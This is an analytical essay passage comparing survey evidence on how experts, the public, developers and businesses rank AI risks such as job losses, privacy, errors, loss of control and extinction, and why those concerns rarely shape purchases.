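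On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). They also weighed the two differently. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's. But the gap varied widely from one scenario to another:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
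|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |

The public and the experts nearly agreed about the risk of job losses. The experts were more worried than the public about an AI that knows everything about them, so chatbot users who fear for their privacy have considerable expert support. The two groups disagreed most about the likelihood of extinction, loneliness and loss of control, which the public thought much more likely than the experts did.

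Some of the gap on extinction may come from hasty answers. The public gave an AI that destroys humanity a value of −43, slightly better than the −51 for an AI that supervises people's private lives, a ranking few people can have meant. Respondents who hurry tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which would make extinction look both less terrible and more likely than they thought it was. The experts' figures have a different weakness, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario (119 × 15 / 71).

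The answers are also old, dating from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a wave of news coverage (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*). Slovic and his colleagues could check experts' ratings against records of deaths, but no such records exist for loss of control, so the AI experts' confidence doesn't show that they were right.

### Worried about extinction, but more worried about jobs

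In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 people in the United States 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each.

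Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to something outside their experience. The test did not measure any of these possible explanations. It also used only three messages per theme, and one poorly received line about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. The researchers are campaigners looking for ways to mobilise the public, which is a reason for caution, but they take the danger of extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

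Polls published eleven months later seemed to give different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had described a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this. People in the AI industry had recently issued warnings, so the public may have become more worried since the message test.

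Both results can be true even if nobody changed their mind. Poll respondents say whether a risk concerns them, while participants in the message test had to choose between risks. Someone who worries about extinction, but slightly more about her job, will tell a pollster that extinction concerns her and still choose the message about jobs.

A survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 measured both. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction and left AI off their list. That is more than nine in ten of those who expected it:

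25 / 27 ≈ 93 percent

Voters could name only two issues, so those who left out AI may still care about its risks. A person who can't pay this month's rent may put the cost of living first whatever she thinks about AI. She may also expect extinction to be a long way off, or doubt that any politician could prevent it.

The wording of a question matters too. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March 2026, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. The 41 percent is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 percent, because YouGov did not name AI and asked about the end of humanity rather than a threat to its survival. But the two figures show that it is risky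 to quote a single poll as the public's view.

### Why this worry rarely affects purchases

There is little sign that Americans pay more for AI from careful companies, even though nearly three-quarters are concerned about human survival. One customer's subscription makes almost no difference to human survival, or to whether powerful AI has an off switch.

Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers. If all of them left in protest, it would become more careful, and everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would fall by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this is worth $10,000 to each subscriber. But if each departure contributes an equal share of the effect, the benefit to a subscriber of her own departure is:

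0.001 × $10,000,000 / 10,000,000 = $0.001

A tenth of a cent will not outweigh even a tiny difference in price or quality. Her departure would also protect billions of other people, so it may be well worth the trouble to someone who cares about them. As a purchase for her own protection, it makes no sense. (All the figures except the value of a life are invented.)

Misuse has the same problem in a milder form. Quinnipiac's pollsters found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. But someone who pays extra for a chatbot that refuses to help with scams is mainly protecting strangers, and a scammer can use a different chatbot. The paying user may even find the refusals annoying, as some of the Claude users in Anthropic's study did.

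Worried customers also cannot buy protection from a catastrophe the way they can pay for a plan that keeps their chats out of training. Even if they choose the most careful company, a careless rival's model could still harm them.

Even if a company did offer something to reduce the risk of extinction, buyers would have little reason to believe it. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe. A guarantee, one of Akerlof's remedies for when buyers cannot judge quality, would be worthless because nobody could collect on it after an extinction.

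Distrust may reduce sales without creating a market for safer products. When asked in Noetel's survey what stops people using AI, 57 percent named privacy and 32 percent said they did not trust the companies that make it. Sales figures don't include people who avoid AI altogether because they consider it unsafe.

Much of the demand for safety goes to governments instead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Noetel's survey, 80 percent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and Noetel, who also worked on the Delphi study, argues for more regulation. Still, a law can bind every company at once, and voters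 can support it without trusting any of them.

### What practitioners may see that researchers miss

The table compares the four groups. Its entries come from different questions and samples, so they show only roughly how prominent each risk is.

| Risk | Users and the public | Developers | Businesses | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Most common worry among Claude users | Most common risk at IBM | Leading worry of small firms | 4% of AI researchers' answers |
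| Leaks and loss of privacy | High when asked, lower unprompted | Often first at IBM, but 3% of model-card mentions | Leading worry of large firms | 4% of answers, but high risk in the German study |
| Malicious use | Strong worry in polls, little effect on purchases | 4% of model-card mentions | Mostly as a threat to their own security | First in O’Donovan and colleagues' survey, near the top in the Delphi study |
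| Job losses | Second most common worry among Claude users | Rarely considered | Expected mainly in other industries | 7% of answers, and high in the Delphi study even with safeguards |
| Concentrated power | One motive for the ChatGPT boycott | Almost absent from model cards | Felt as contract terms they cannot change | Among the top five in the Delphi study |
| Loss of control or extinction | 73% concerned, but seldom a priority | Under 1% of model-card mentions | Not a leading worry in the UK studies | First worry of few AI researchers, much more prominent among risk specialists |

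The widest gap may concern ordinary mistakes. Users, developers and small firms all put them at or near the top, while few researchers named them as their main worry. Practitioners meet these mistakes every week, and small losses can add up to a large one. If a million firms each lose $500 a year to AI errors, the total over five years is:

1,000,000 × $500 × 5 = $2.5 billion

In the Delphi study, a loss of that size counts as severe, the second-highest level. But no single firm would have anything worth reporting to an incident database, and a specialist who pictures one large accident could easily overlook the combined loss.

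The Delphi results offer weak evidence that this happens. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the specialists could choose any three risks that concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the specialists cared about, or that people notice different risks outside their own field.

The public may also have noticed AI's effect on relationships early. In the German survey, ordinary people thought AI was likely to lead to loneliness, while the experts thought it unlikely. By mid-2024, reduced social interaction was the fourth most common harm AI researchers chose from a list. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which people with few friends who relied heavily on AI companions reported lower well-being. This does not prove that the public was right, because lonely people may be more likely to seek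 out such companions. But people can judge how a chatbot fits into their friends' and children's lives without knowing how it works.

Researchers and the British public, given the same list of harms, agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, which can be serious for someone who cannot get past a chatbot to report that her benefits have stopped.

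Developers know about faults that are easy to miss when risks are grouped into broad categories. In some model cards, they warn that a model has trouble with particular dialects or with texts longer than 128 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). A clinic choosing software to transcribe patients' speech can do much more with a warning about dialects than with a general statement that AI may increase inequality, even if the statement is true and describes a larger harm.

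Businesses learn who pays when something goes wrong. Risk specialists may hold model developers most responsible, but a supplier's contract can leave a small firm with most of the loss.
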